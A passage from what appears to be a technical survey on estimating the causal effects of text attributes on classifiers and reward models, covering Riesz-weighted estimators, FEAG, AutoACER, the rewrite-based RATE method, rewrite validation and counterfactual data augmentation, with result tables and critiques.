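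Neubrander and colleagues mask the words that define the attribute while the network learns its representation, and they penalise extreme propensities. This brought 87% to 98% of reviews into the usable range. In one setting with strong confounding, the bias fell to 0.10, compared with 0.19 for one version of Gui and Veitch's method and 0.23 with no adjustment. A bias of 0.10 would still spoil a training target. They also tried erasing every linear trace of the attribute from a simpler representation, but this brought back the unadjusted estimate because confounders predict the attribute by definition, so the erasure removed them too. Masking avoids this problem but requires a list of the words that define the attribute, which is easy to write for an identity word but hard for sarcasm.

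An analyst can also calculate how much the choice of representation matters. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, bound the bias from whatever a representation leaves out:

$$|\text{bias}| \le \sigma\,\nu\,C_Y C_D.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the label model's mean squared error and $\nu^2$ is the average squared weight. The analyst sets $C_Y$ and $C_D$ according to how much the missing information could explain about the label and the weights. A richer representation usually lowers $\sigma$ but raises $\nu$. Lowering every text's chance of containing the attribute from 50% to 1% raises $\nu^2$ from 4 to 101, so the same omission could bias the estimate about five times as much. Dividing the estimated effect by $\sigma\nu$ gives a robustness score that can be computed without knowing the true effect, so it is useful for comparing representations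 on real data.

### A test with planted effects

Bansal and Sharma compared the estimators on comments from CivilComments for which they had set the true effect. They first trained a toxicity classifier with about 78% accuracy. They put the word "Treated" in front of comments that the classifier called toxic and "Untreated" in front of the others, then swapped the word in 1%, 5% or 10% of cases to create overlap. Finally, they redrew the labels so that "Treated" raised the chance of a toxic label by a chosen amount. The table shows the mean error in percentage points for BERT when the true effect was 50 points.

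| Overlap | Direct | Doubly robust, with propensities | Doubly robust, with Riesz weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.4 | 47.3 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 17.4 | 31.4 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 11.6 | 13.2 | 0.1 |

The propensity version did worse than no correction. At 1% overlap, only about 70 of the 7,000 training comments broke the pattern, and their weights should have been near 100. Riesz weights solved the problem for BERT but not for DistilBERT, whose error at 1% overlap was 15.6 points, only slightly below the direct estimate's 17. Each figure is an average over three training runs. The test is also easier than real text, because the confounder is a single yes-or-no property and switching the attribute changes one word at the front.

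Frees and Pollack (2025), in *CausalSent*, tried to reproduce the method on film reviews and found it fragile. They planted effects between −50 and +50 points using an arbitrary word such as "artichoke". With a single linear layer predicting sentiment on top of a frozen DistilBERT, the estimates averaged −47, −27, +27 and +47 points for true effects of −50, −25, +25 and +50. With a deeper network in place of that layer, all four estimates fell between −8 and +3. When they trained DistilBERT too, some estimates went beyond 100 points, which is impossible for a yes-or-no label. On CivilComments, the version tuned for film reviews overestimated effects by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

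Frees and Pollack also apply their method to a real word, "love", in film reviews. Reviews containing it are 18.4 points more likely to be positive, but they estimate the word's own effect at 2.9 points. This is plausible, since many of the reviews use "love" to describe the plot or mention the film *Love Actually*. However, their range of 2.3 to 3.4 points reflects only variation between training settings, so it would not reveal an error common to all of them.

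### Looking for annotator bias

An estimated effect can also point to prejudiced labels, if a word that should not make a comment toxic has a large effect on its label. Bansal and Sharma estimated such effects in a version of CivilComments with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments.

| Word | Comments with the word labelled toxic | Estimated effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| gay | 66% | 22.3 |
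| racist | 75% | 14.6 |
| black | 69% | 12.9 |
| white | 67% | 9.9 |
| hate | 68% | 5.8 |
| president | 55% | 0.19 |
| guys | 58% | 0.13 |

The estimates can differ widely for words with similar raw percentages. "Hate" and "gay" appear in toxic comments about equally often, but the estimated effect of "gay" is almost four times that of "hate". For "guys", the adjustment removes nearly all of the association with toxicity.

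Bansal and Sharma say that the figures for "gay" and "black" may indicate annotator bias. The figures may also reflect abuse that the network failed to adjust for. In *Causal Effect Regularization*, Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023) resampled CivilComments so that the race mentioned in a comment (black or white) matched the toxicity label in 50% to 99% of cases. A Riesz-based estimate of race's effect rose from 6 points to 27 as the match rate increased. The labels came from the same annotation project throughout, so annotator prejudice can't explain the rise. The 22-point figure for "gay" is therefore a good reason to have new annotators label comments with the word changed, but it doesn't measure how prejudiced the original annotators were.

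### Penalising the gap

Once an estimate $\tau_j$ is available for each of $m$ attributes, the most direct way to use it is to add a penalty to the ordinary loss $\mathcal{L}$. In Bansal and Sharma's version, the total is

$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(f(X^j, 1) - f(X^j, 0) - \tau_j\big)^2,$$

where $X^j$ is the text apart from attribute $j$. If adding a word raises the model's output by 0.6 and the estimated effect is 0.2, the penalty is (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.16 times $\lambda$. Setting $\tau_j$ to zero trains the model to ignore the attribute.

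Frees and Pollack define the penalty for each text separately, so it is zero only if the model's effect on every text equals the average effect. Suppose "8/10" should have no effect on reviews that are already clear and an effect of 0.4 on ambiguous ones, with equal numbers of each. A model that learns these effects exactly has the correct average of 0.2 but is penalised by $0.04\lambda$ on every review, while a model with an effect of 0.2 on every review is not penalised. The penalty therefore discourages the sensitivity to context that makes such attributes worth keeping. Penalising only the average, or estimating separate effects for different kinds of text, would avoid this.

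### Labelling new texts by the estimated effect

Bansal and Sharma preferred to change the training data, because they found this easier to scale and optimise. Their method, Feature Effect Augmentation (FEAG), makes a copy of each text with the attribute switched and uses the estimate to choose the copy's label. For a positive effect $\tau$, the rule has two parts:

- When the copy gains the attribute, a label of 1 stays as it is. A random share $\tau / P(Y=0 \mid T=0)$ of the labels of 0 become 1.
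- When the copy loses the attribute, a label of 0 stays as it is. A random share $\tau / P(Y=1 \mid T=1)$ of the labels of 1 become 0. (The published rule has the first denominator in both places, which is correct only if the two probabilities are equal.)

Suppose adding a word raises the share of toxic comments by 20 percentage points, and 80% of the comments without the word are harmless. FEAG adds the word to every comment that lacks it and relabels 0.2/0.8 = 25% of the harmless ones as toxic, so the toxic share rises from 20% to 40%. This gives the correct average effect, but some individual labels may be wrong, because FEAG is as likely to relabel a thank-you note as a borderline insult.

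Bansal and Sharma tested FEAG on three datasets: the comments with the planted word (a true effect of 50 points and an overlap of 5%), a subset of CivilComments in which "kill" was strongly correlated with toxicity, and film reviews containing a numerical rating. In the reviews, they replaced ratings of 7, 8 or 9 with the word "Treated" and deleted ratings of 2, 3 or 4. The last two columns of the table give BERT's accuracy on examples that go against the correlation.

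| Data and method | All examples | Harmless or negative, with the attribute | Toxic or positive, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted word: ordinary training | 87.8% | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Planted word: FEAG, estimated effect | 87.6% | 4.1% | 7.8% |
| Planted word: FEAG, zero effect | 87.0% | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| Planted word: deleting the word | 82.8% | 28.1% | 37.5% |
| "Kill": ordinary training | 79.4% | 5.8% | 81.7% |
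| "Kill": FEAG, estimated effect | 79.7% | 10.1% | 80.3% |
| "Kill": FEAG, zero effect | 78.9% | 11.6% | 79.4% |
| "Kill": deleting the word | 78.4% | 15.2% | 83.1% |
| Film rating: ordinary training | 89.0% | 5.8% | 20.8% |
| Film rating: FEAG, estimated effect | 89.4% | 15.3% | 43.3% |
| Film rating: FEAG, zero effect | 89.3% | 33.3% | 46.8% |
| Film rating: deleting the rating | 78.7% | 79.4% | 69.3% |

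FEAG keeps total accuracy about level, as Bansal and Sharma emphasise, but its gains on examples that break the correlation are mostly small. In the test with "kill", the FEAG classifier still misclassified nine out of ten harmless comments containing the word. Two methods that resample or reweight the training groups raised accuracy on those comments to 28.3% and 44.9%, but lowered total accuracy by 2 and 6 points respectively.

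The planted-word results are a poor test of any method. The planted effect of 50 points is so large that even a classifier that knew the original labels would have no reason to predict against the word. When "Treated" is present, an originally toxic comment is certain to be labelled toxic, and an originally harmless one has an even chance. One of the comparison methods relied almost entirely on the word, and it had the highest total accuracy, at 87.9%. A correct classifier would therefore have low accuracy in the last two columns, and deleting the word raises that accuracy by ignoring a real effect.

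For the film reviews, the choice between deleting ratings and using FEAG with the estimated effect depends on how often the ratings are misleading. They were misleading in about a tenth of the test reviews, and deleting ratings roughly doubled the total number of errors on that test set. If the groups that follow the pattern are averaged, and likewise the groups that break it, deletion becomes better once about 29% of reviews break the pattern. The estimated effect of 52.5 points is also hard to interpret, because film reviews may be label-first, and Bansal and Sharma acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold for these data.

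The zero-effect rows suggest that FEAG did not reach its targets. A classifier that ignored the rating should perform much like one that never saw it, but the two perform very differently in the table. One likely reason is that the new texts counted only a tenth as much as the original ones in the loss. Better group results also do not necessarily mean that the effect estimate was more accurate. On the film reviews, FEAG averaged 71.2% across the four combinations of label and attribute with propensity-based estimates, the least accurate kind in the planted test, and 63.4% with Riesz estimates.

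### AutoACER and when effects are recoverable

Kumar and colleagues deal with the case where nobody knows which attributes are spurious. Their method, AutoACER, estimates every candidate attribute's effect on the label and trains the classifier to match those estimates, so it doesn't have to sort attributes into spurious and genuine. They also give the conditions under which an attribute's effect can be estimated from the data.

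In the first case, the text alone determines the label, as when annotators see nothing else. The effect then follows from

$$P(Y \mid do(A)) = \sum_x P(Y \mid x)\,P(x \mid do(A)).$$

In practice, the analyst needs a way to edit texts to show how they would read with the attribute set to each value. The formula also uses the correct label probabilities for the edited texts. A classifier that has learned a shortcut gets those probabilities wrong, so a recoverable effect may still be hard to estimate from a limited dataset.

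In the second case, the analyst has recorded every attribute that affects the label, and the attributes do not affect one another. It is then enough to adjust for the other recorded attributes $v$:

$$P(Y \mid do(A)) = \sum_v P(v)\,P(Y \mid A, v).$$

Neither formula works if something unrecorded influences both the attribute and the label without going through the text. Kumar and colleagues also give no guarantee for label-first data.

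Their loss adds a penalty like Bansal and Sharma's, with strength $R$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + R\sum_i \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(x) - f(x'_i) - \tau_i\big)^2\Big],$$

where $x'_i$ is the text with attribute $i$ switched. They round each estimate to one of a few values, such as 0, 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, before using it.

Kumar and colleagues argue that the estimates need not be accurate as long as they rank the attributes correctly. Their proof concerns a linear classifier whose input has a separate part for each attribute. It replaces the penalty above with a simpler one that adds $1/|\tau_i|$ for each unit of weight on attribute $i$. Suppose the estimate is 0.29 for a genuine attribute and 0.15 for a spurious one whose true effect is zero. The penalty per unit of weight is then 3.4 for the genuine attribute and 6.7 for the spurious one. If the total size of the weights is fixed and the penalty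 is strong enough, the best classifier puts all its weight on the genuine attribute, even though the estimate for the spurious one is badly wrong. The theorem is weaker when there are more attributes. It shows that the loss is lower for a classifier using only genuine attributes than for the standard one that uses both kinds, provided the genuine effects are larger by a sufficient factor.

Kumar and colleagues tested AutoACER on Syn-Text, 1,000 artificial sentences made from a few fixed words, and on Twitter-AAE, a set of tweets with sentiment labels. In the tweets, the spurious attribute was the author's race, inferred from whether the tweet was in African-American or Standard American English. The table shows the Riesz-based estimates of the spurious attribute's effect, in points, as the correlation increases. The true effect is zero in Syn-Text, and they expect it to be zero in the tweets.

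| How often the correlated variables agree | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-Text, confounder recorded | 0 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Syn-Text, confounder hidden | 6 | 31 | 58 | 70 |
| Twitter-AAE | 2 | 12 | 27 | 37 |

These estimates come from the network's label output without the doubly robust correction, as the correction had made them worse on Syn-Text. They are least accurate when the correlation is strongest, which is when practitioners most need them.

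On the hidden-confounder version of Syn-Text, AutoACER still had the best average accuracy across the groups at every level of correlation. On the tweets, its accuracy was similar to that of ordinary training, but its predictions changed less than any other method's when GPT-3.5 rewrote a tweet in the other dialect. (The rewrites sometimes changed more than the dialect. For example, GPT-3.5 added the hashtag "#CrackerBarrelCravings" to a plain remark about mashed potatoes at a restaurant, which could change the sentiment.) A competing method was more accurate on the tweets but relied on dialect even more than ordinary training did.

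The theorem about ranking can't explain the Syn-Text result. The genuine attribute's true effect there was 29 points, and its estimates stayed close to that. Once the agreement reached 80%, both the direct and the Riesz estimates were higher for the spurious attribute than for the genuine one. In another test, Kumar and colleagues deliberately supplied wrong effects for the spurious attribute, some above 50 points. The classifier still relied on that attribute very little, so its responses did not match the supplied effects.

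The printed loss suggests a simpler explanation. Let $d$ be the change in the model's output when a text gains the attribute, and let $\tau$ be the estimated effect. The loss subtracts the output for the edited text from the output for the original, so the penalty is $(d - \tau)^2$ for texts that have the attribute and $(-d - \tau)^2$ for texts that don't. With equal numbers of both, the average penalty is $d^2 + \tau^2$, which is smallest when $d$ is zero, whatever the estimate. Kumar and colleagues may have reversed the sign for the second group in their code. If they didn't, AutoACER was training the classifier to ignore attributes instead of matching their effects, which would explain why it tolerates bad estimates.

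### Larger models

The classifiers in these experiments are small even by the standards of 2023. Most are BERT or DistilBERT, and the Syn-Text classifier averages word vectors. Later work on the estimators has mostly kept to small models. Frees and Pollack built a version on Llama 3 but found it too slow to train on a single Apple laptop chip, and Neubrander and colleagues still used DistilBERT in 2026.

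This matters less for the estimate than for the training that follows. An attribute's effect on the label is a property of the texts and their annotators, so a team could estimate it with DistilBERT and use the result to fine-tune a much larger model. A larger model might not estimate the effect better, since its richer representation could reduce overlap. But none of these experiments tests whether a penalty or relabelled copies would change the behaviour of a current language model.

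Large language models have mainly been used in this work to produce the texts. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders to find a feature and steer a model to write texts that vary in it. Naive estimates from these texts were still significantly biased because the feature remained mixed with the rest of the text, and reducing the error required a further statistical adjustment.

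## Measuring the effect of style and content by rewriting whole texts

Estimates from existing data need comparable texts with and without the attribute, and these can be hard to find for an attribute like politeness. Rewriting creates the missing versions. No single word makes an answer long, polite or vague, so a person or a language model rewrites the whole text instead of replacing one masked word. A reward model or classifier then scores both versions, and the difference in scores estimates the attribute's effect on that model. To learn the effect on the label as well, people have to judge the same pairs, as they did in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025).

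### What a rewrite should hold fixed

A good rewrite normally preserves the facts, the answer to the question and the degree of certainty. It also preserves grammar and layout, unless one of these is the attribute under study.

It is hard to rewrite a text so that only one attribute changes. Bharadwaj and colleagues give an example that starts with a one-sentence answer about the benefits of exercise. The longer version adds a recommendation of at least 30 minutes of aerobic exercise a day, mentions cortisol, and says only that people "may" benefit. If a reward model scores it higher, the reason could be the length, the extra advice or the caution. Part of the problem is deciding what "longer" means. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, point out that the wording of the instruction defines the attribute, so "more helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information"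 are different interventions.

Rewriters also make changes that nobody requested. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to change nothing except the attribute, but it corrected typos anyway. When the text was a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it. Neutral texts were also a problem because they had no sentiment to reverse. After two rewrites, a plain question about whether clothes should be folded to the same size contained the phrase "annoyingly the same size".

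Sometimes the rewriter returns the text unchanged. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, asked three open-weight models to edit texts in six languages so that a classifier would change its prediction. The models returned the original text in 6.7% of cases on a topic dataset and 2.1% on a dataset of sentence pairs. An unchanged text passes any test of preserved meaning, but it biases the estimated effect towards zero.

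The smallest edit is sometimes the wrong one, because changing one property of a text can affect others. In a CV, for instance, a different education might also imply a different work history, and an analyst has to decide whether that indirect change belongs to the effect. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses a causal model of how texts such as CVs arise. The researchers changed one property, let the change carry through to the properties that depend on it, and had a language model write the new text. Toker and colleagues regard edits written by people as only an imperfect proxy for such versions, because those edits do not come from an intervention in the process that produces the texts.

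### How RATE works

RATE, which stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, accepts that rewrites are imperfect and tries to put the same imperfections on both sides of the comparison. Take an invented answer that is polite but full of typos:

1. A reward model gives the original a score of 2.0.
2. A language model rewrites the answer to make it impolite. This version scores 3.1.
3. The language model rewrites that version to make it polite again. The result scores 3.4.

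Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives 2.0 − 3.1 = −1.1, so politeness seems to lower the score. RATE instead compares the two rewrites, which gives 3.4 − 3.1 = +0.3. The estimates differ because the first rewrite also corrected the typos. If correcting them added 1.4 points and removing the politeness subtracted 0.3, the score would rise by 1.1. There were no typos left to correct in the second rewrite, so only the politeness changed.

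One of Reber and colleagues' real examples follows this pattern. The original reply, which their dataset labels negative in sentiment, asks what the user means by "task rabbit" and scores 0.077. GPT-4o's positive rewrite explains the service instead and scores 0.108. The version rewritten to be negative again keeps the explanation and scores 0.094. Comparing the original with the positive rewrite would give an effect of 0.031 points for positive sentiment, but RATE estimates only 0.014 because it compares the two rewrites, which both answer the question.

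Write $R(y)$ for the score of text $y$ and $\text{Re}(y, w)$ for a rewrite that sets the attribute to $w$. For the $n_1$ texts that have the attribute, the estimated effect is

$$\widehat{\text{ATT}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1}\big[R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y_i,0))\big].$$

For the $n_0$ texts without it, the order is reversed:

$$\widehat{\text{ATU}} = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0}\big[R(\text{Re}(y_i,1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,1),0))\big].$$

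The estimate for all texts weights the two by their numbers:

$$\widehat{\text{ATE}} = \frac{n_1}{n_0+n_1}\widehat{\text{ATT}} + \frac{n_0}{n_0+n_1}\widehat{\text{ATU}}.$$

The effect of removing an attribute from texts that have it can differ a lot from the effect of adding it to texts that lack it. For example, making helpful answers unhelpful may lower their scores more than making unhelpful answers helpful raises theirs, so the analyst should choose the effect that fits the question. The method is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o.

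### When the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues divide a text into the attribute $w$, the properties $z$ that rewriting never changes (such as the topic), and the properties $\xi$ that it may change by accident (such as typos). They assume that the score is a sum, $A(w,z) + B(\xi)$. For a text with the attribute, RATE's difference is then

$$A(1,z) - A(0,z) + B(\xi_2) - B(\xi_1),$$

where $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are the accidental properties after the first and second rewrites. If both come from the same distribution, the last two terms cancel on average and leave the effect of the attribute. With a single rewrite, the original's own typos and habits take the place of $\xi_2$, and nothing makes them cancel.

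This argument requires the score to be additive. If a reward model penalizes rudeness more in a tidy answer than in a sloppy one, RATE measures the effect in tidy answers, which may not be the ones the analyst cares about.

It also requires that the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the edit. This means, in part, that the second rewrite must leave the text in the same general condition as the first. A rewriter that corrects typos meets this requirement, because it can correct them only once, but one that adds a little polish every time does not. Suppose the polish added by each rewrite raises the score by 0.7 points, and politeness lowers it by 0.4. The score would go from 2.0 to 2.0 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 3.1 when the first rewrite removes the politeness, then to 3.1 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 3.4 when the second restores it, as in the example.

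A third rewrite, making the answer impolite again, would distinguish between these explanations. The score should return to 3.1 if the rewriter only corrected typos, but reach 4.5 if each rewrite adds more polish. Accumulated polish raises the estimate for texts with the attribute and lowers it by the same amount for texts without it, so it biases the overall average less when the two groups are about equal in size.

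### How RATE performed in tests

Reber and colleagues introduced correlations of increasing strength into three sets of texts and compared three estimators. The naive estimator compares the average scores of original texts with and without the attribute. The second uses one rewrite of each text, and the third uses two.

| Attribute and scoring model | Planted correlation | Expected effect | Naive | Single rewrite | RATE |
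|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting with a vowel; reward model | Typos in reviews that start with a vowel | About zero | Increasingly negative | Increasingly negative | Near zero |
| Length; sentiment classifier | Long reviews are positive | About zero | Changes strongly | Near zero, but drifts negative | Near zero and stable |
| Helpfulness; reward model | Helpful answers are complex | Positive and constant | Grows | Roughly constant | Roughly constant, and slightly more stable |

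In the first test, one review with typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, changing "It was great" to "Great", but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite, which restored the opening vowel, also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite therefore gives an effect of −2.0 for starting with a vowel, while RATE, which compares the two rewrites, gives zero.

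The second test used about 9,000 film reviews. The share of long reviews rose from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and fell from 50% to zero among negative ones. The third test used 5,148 answers from the HelpSteer dataset, with an equally wide range of correlations.

These results show that RATE's estimates are robust to correlations in the data, but they are weaker evidence about the rewriter's own biases. Changing the first letter of a review gives the rewriter little opportunity to introduce side effects that depend on the direction of the rewrite. Changing helpfulness gives it much more, but the true effect of helpfulness is unknown, and an estimate with a constant bias would be as stable as a correct one.

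On existing reward models, the naive method gave much larger estimates than RATE for the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller estimates for the effect of sentiment. NCSOFT had built one of these models to reduce several biases of another, including a preference for length. By RATE's estimate, the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported "length bias" in reward models may come from naive evaluation, though this conclusion depends on how GPT-4o lengthens and shortens text.

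### When side effects depend on the direction

For some attributes, such as length, the side effects of rewriting almost have to differ between the two texts in a pair. A longer answer has to contain more material, and a rewriter often adds new facts, which it removes when shortening. These facts appear only in the longer text of each pair, so RATE counts their value as an effect of length.

Rewriting a text's sentiment can cause the same problem. Another of Reber and colleagues' examples lists what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do for a student. GPT-4o made it negative by writing "unable to", which also reversed the claim, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. Rewriting it to be positive again restored the claim as well as the tone, and the score rose to 0.109. RATE estimates an effect of 0.070 from the two rewrites, but much of that may be a penalty for a false or useless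 answer. The second rewrite cannot correct this error, because the false claim appears only in the negative version. A third would not reveal it either, since the score would fall again.

A rewriting model's own biases can also make it easier to change an attribute in one direction than in the other. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that classifiers more often labelled authors as Democrats after language models had rewritten their texts, even when the author was a Republican. The shift was large and appeared with three models, even when they were told only to correct grammar or rephrase. When asked to change political slant, such a model may produce left-leaning versions that are more strongly marked than its right-leaning ones. *CLEAR* (2025), which studies how models rewrite arguments, cites evidence that model-written text also tends to be more positive than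 human text, so a request for a negative review may produce only a mild one. Matton and colleagues add that one direction may need only a small, natural substitution while the other needs a longer or less fluent rewrite.

The simplest way to look for such problems is to compare all the versions with the attribute to all those without it on length, spelling errors, number of factual claims and strength of tone. If the two groups consistently differ in anything other than the attribute, the estimate includes the effect of that difference too.

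A gap between the success rates of adding and removing a behaviour can be another warning that the rewriter changes more than intended. *RewardExplainer* adds a behaviour to the lower-scoring of two answers and removes it from the higher-scoring one. For one reward model, the score moved as predicted after 65% of additions and 59% of removals, but only 48% of the proposed behaviours passed both tests. Additions succeeded more often than removals in eight of nine combinations of reward model and fully trained explainer. A rewriter that improves every text could cause this pattern, because the improvement would add to the gain from an addition and offset the loss from a removal. The two edits also start from different answers, which could explain the pattern too.

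### Checking the rewrites

Automatic checks catch the crudest failures. To change the gender in biographies, Matton and colleagues used Claude Opus to make the edit and Claude Sonnet to judge it, giving Sonnet only the original, the rewrite and the target gender. Opus could correct a failed edit once. Software then checked, among other things, that the text had changed, that its gendered words matched the target and that its length was between 0.75 and 1.30 times the original. They discarded edits that still failed. The resulting estimate describes only texts that are easy to rewrite, so the number of failures in each direction is worth reporting.

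Checks on meaning are less dependable, and rewriting the whole text makes them worse. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one change of meaning in each of 80 passages, such as replacing "roughly 1.5 percent" with "exactly 1.5 percent". One version left the rest of the passage unchanged. In another, a language model reworded everything except the altered sentence. Four AI judges decided whether each version preserved the original meaning. The table shows how often they wrongly approved it.

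| Judge | Only the planted change | Passage also reworded | Reworded, judge given a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

The checklist told judges to check every factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and causal claim, and whether something was possible or necessary. Without it, DeepSeek approved one passage even though it described the change as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". The checklist is easy to add and clearly useful, but a strict judge may also reject good rewrites. Kaliutau's experiment did not measure how often this happens, because its only acceptable versions differed from the original by a heading. A review of 24 reworded passages also found that the rewording may have introduced a further change of meaning in 20 of them.

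*Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 AI judges with 90 people on whether an edit had changed a text's correct label. Judges agreed best with people when they came from a different model family than the rewriter and had not been fine-tuned on the dataset. Even the best judge's estimate of the share of successful edits was off by 23 percentage points on average. People found that every sampled edit of SNLI's sentence pairs had changed the label, while the judges' figures ranged from 38% to 86%. All the rewriters and judges date from early 2025 or before, so current models may do better, but Kaliutau's results with 2026 models are a reason to keep people involved in checking edits.

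Human audits usually find that most edits succeed, as Ravuru and Srivastava's did. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), a language model edited papers to add reasoning flaws. Annotators found that 90.2% of the edits had the intended effect, but only 79.4% were minimal. An edit can therefore change the intended attribute and still be a poor basis for estimating that attribute's effect.

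People also disagree about what counts as the same meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four researchers judged rewrites of 282 claims and considered 81.8% of them consistent with the originals. The share fell to 74.5% when the rewriting instruction was to impress reviewers. Agreement between the researchers was low, with a kappa of 0.25 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One annotator's approval is therefore weak evidence that a rewrite kept the meaning. An audit should have several people judge each pair, and include enough pairs in each direction to compare error rates between directions.

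The smaller the effect being measured, the more accurate the rewrites need to be. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) uses original and rewritten texts to find biases that a panel of AI judges shares. It shows that the calibration is accurate only if both the sampling error and the systematic error are small compared with the judges' response to the intended change. Adding more pairs reduces the sampling error but not the systematic error. For example, if every longer version also contains better advice, the measured effect of length will include the effect of the better advice, however many pairs are used.

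## Adding counterfactual examples to the training data

Counterfactual data augmentation adds an edited copy of each text to the training data, with a suitable label, so that the unwanted attribute stops predicting the label. An editor can make the copy in two ways. On the invented forum, the editor could add the identity word to comments that lack it, delete it from comments that contain it, and keep each comment's label. Or the editor could leave the word alone, make every toxic comment harmless and every harmless comment toxic, and flip the labels.

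| Training data | Toxic comments among those with the word | Toxic comments among those without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 156 of 400 (39%) | 64 of 600 (10.7%) | 28.3 points |
| With twins that switch the word and keep the label | 220 of 1,000 (22%) | 220 of 1,000 (22%) | 0 |
| With twins that keep the word and flip the label | 400 of 800 (50%) | 600 of 1,200 (50%) | 0 |

Either way, the word by itself no longer helps a classifier lower its loss. Switching the word leaves the rest of the data's statistics alone: insulting comments are still toxic 90% of the time and other comments 5%. But someone has to name the word in advance and be right that it has no effect on the label. (If it has some effect, the twins' labels can follow an estimate of it, as in Bansal and Sharma's FEAG.)

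Flipping the label doesn't require anyone to name the unwanted attribute. Whatever the editor leaves unchanged occurs once with each label, so it can't predict the label by itself. This applies to attributes nobody thought of, but also to any genuine attribute the editor didn't change. Flipping also raises the share of toxic comments from 22% to 50%, so a classifier trained on these data will overestimate toxicity on the real forum unless someone recalibrates it.

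### Film reviews and sentence pairs revised by hand

Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to revise 2,500 film reviews, half of them positive, so that the opposite label applied. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Some replaced adjectives or changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". Others suggested sarcasm by putting words like "deep" in quotation marks. The researchers inspected the revisions and rejected about 2%, which left 2,440 pairs of original and revised reviews, 1,707 of them for training.

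They also had workers revise pairs of premises and hypotheses from SNLI. For each pair, workers rewrote the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels, then did the same with the premise, which produced four revised pairs. Three other workers checked each label, and the team discarded about 9% of the data. The training set had about 1,700 original pairs and 6,664 revised ones. The whole project cost $10,778.

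The table shows the accuracy of BERT and a support vector machine (SVM) on original and revised film reviews. The SVM is a much simpler classifier that here uses only word frequencies.

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400, half of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
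| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 revised | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

The SVM trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on the revised ones. It had learned to associate "horror" with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones, and workers had no reason to edit these words. In the combined data, neither word predicted sentiment. BERT lost much less accuracy on the revised reviews, perhaps because its pretraining included text in which such patterns didn't hold.

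Testing on revised reviews favours models trained on revised reviews, since the same pool of workers wrote both. BERT could tell originals from revisions 77.3% of the time. A model that recognises revisions can still use "horror", treating it as a negative sign in originals and a positive one in revisions. Reviews and posts from other sources are a better test. With 3,400 training reviews, making half of them revisions improved BERT's accuracy by 5.1 points on Amazon reviews, 3.6 points on tweets and 4.1 points on Yelp reviews. Across five types of model and these three sources, models trained on the mixed data did better in 14 of 15 comparisons.

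The results on sentence pairs were less favourable. These are BERT's accuracies:

| Training pairs | Original SNLI | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 8,300, original and revised | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

Revising premises stopped BERT from relying on the hypothesis alone, because the same hypothesis appeared with all three labels. A smaller classifier that saw only hypotheses scored 60.2% on SNLI after training on 8,300 original pairs, but 44.0% after training on the mixed set. BERT's accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs was 4.3 points lower with the mixed set than with the same number of original pairs.

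### Generating the twins automatically

At about five minutes per review, manual revision is slow. Wang and Culotta replaced the workers with a procedure for finding and swapping the words that determine the label:

1. Train a classifier and list the words with the largest weights.
2. For each word, look for two sentences with opposite labels that are nearly identical apart from one listed word each, such as "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book". If BERT's representations of the remaining text have a similarity above 0.95, count the word as causal.
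3. Look up antonyms, and keep those whose weight in the classifier has the opposite sign.
4. In each training text, replace every causal word with an antonym and flip the label.
5. Train a new classifier on the originals and the twins.

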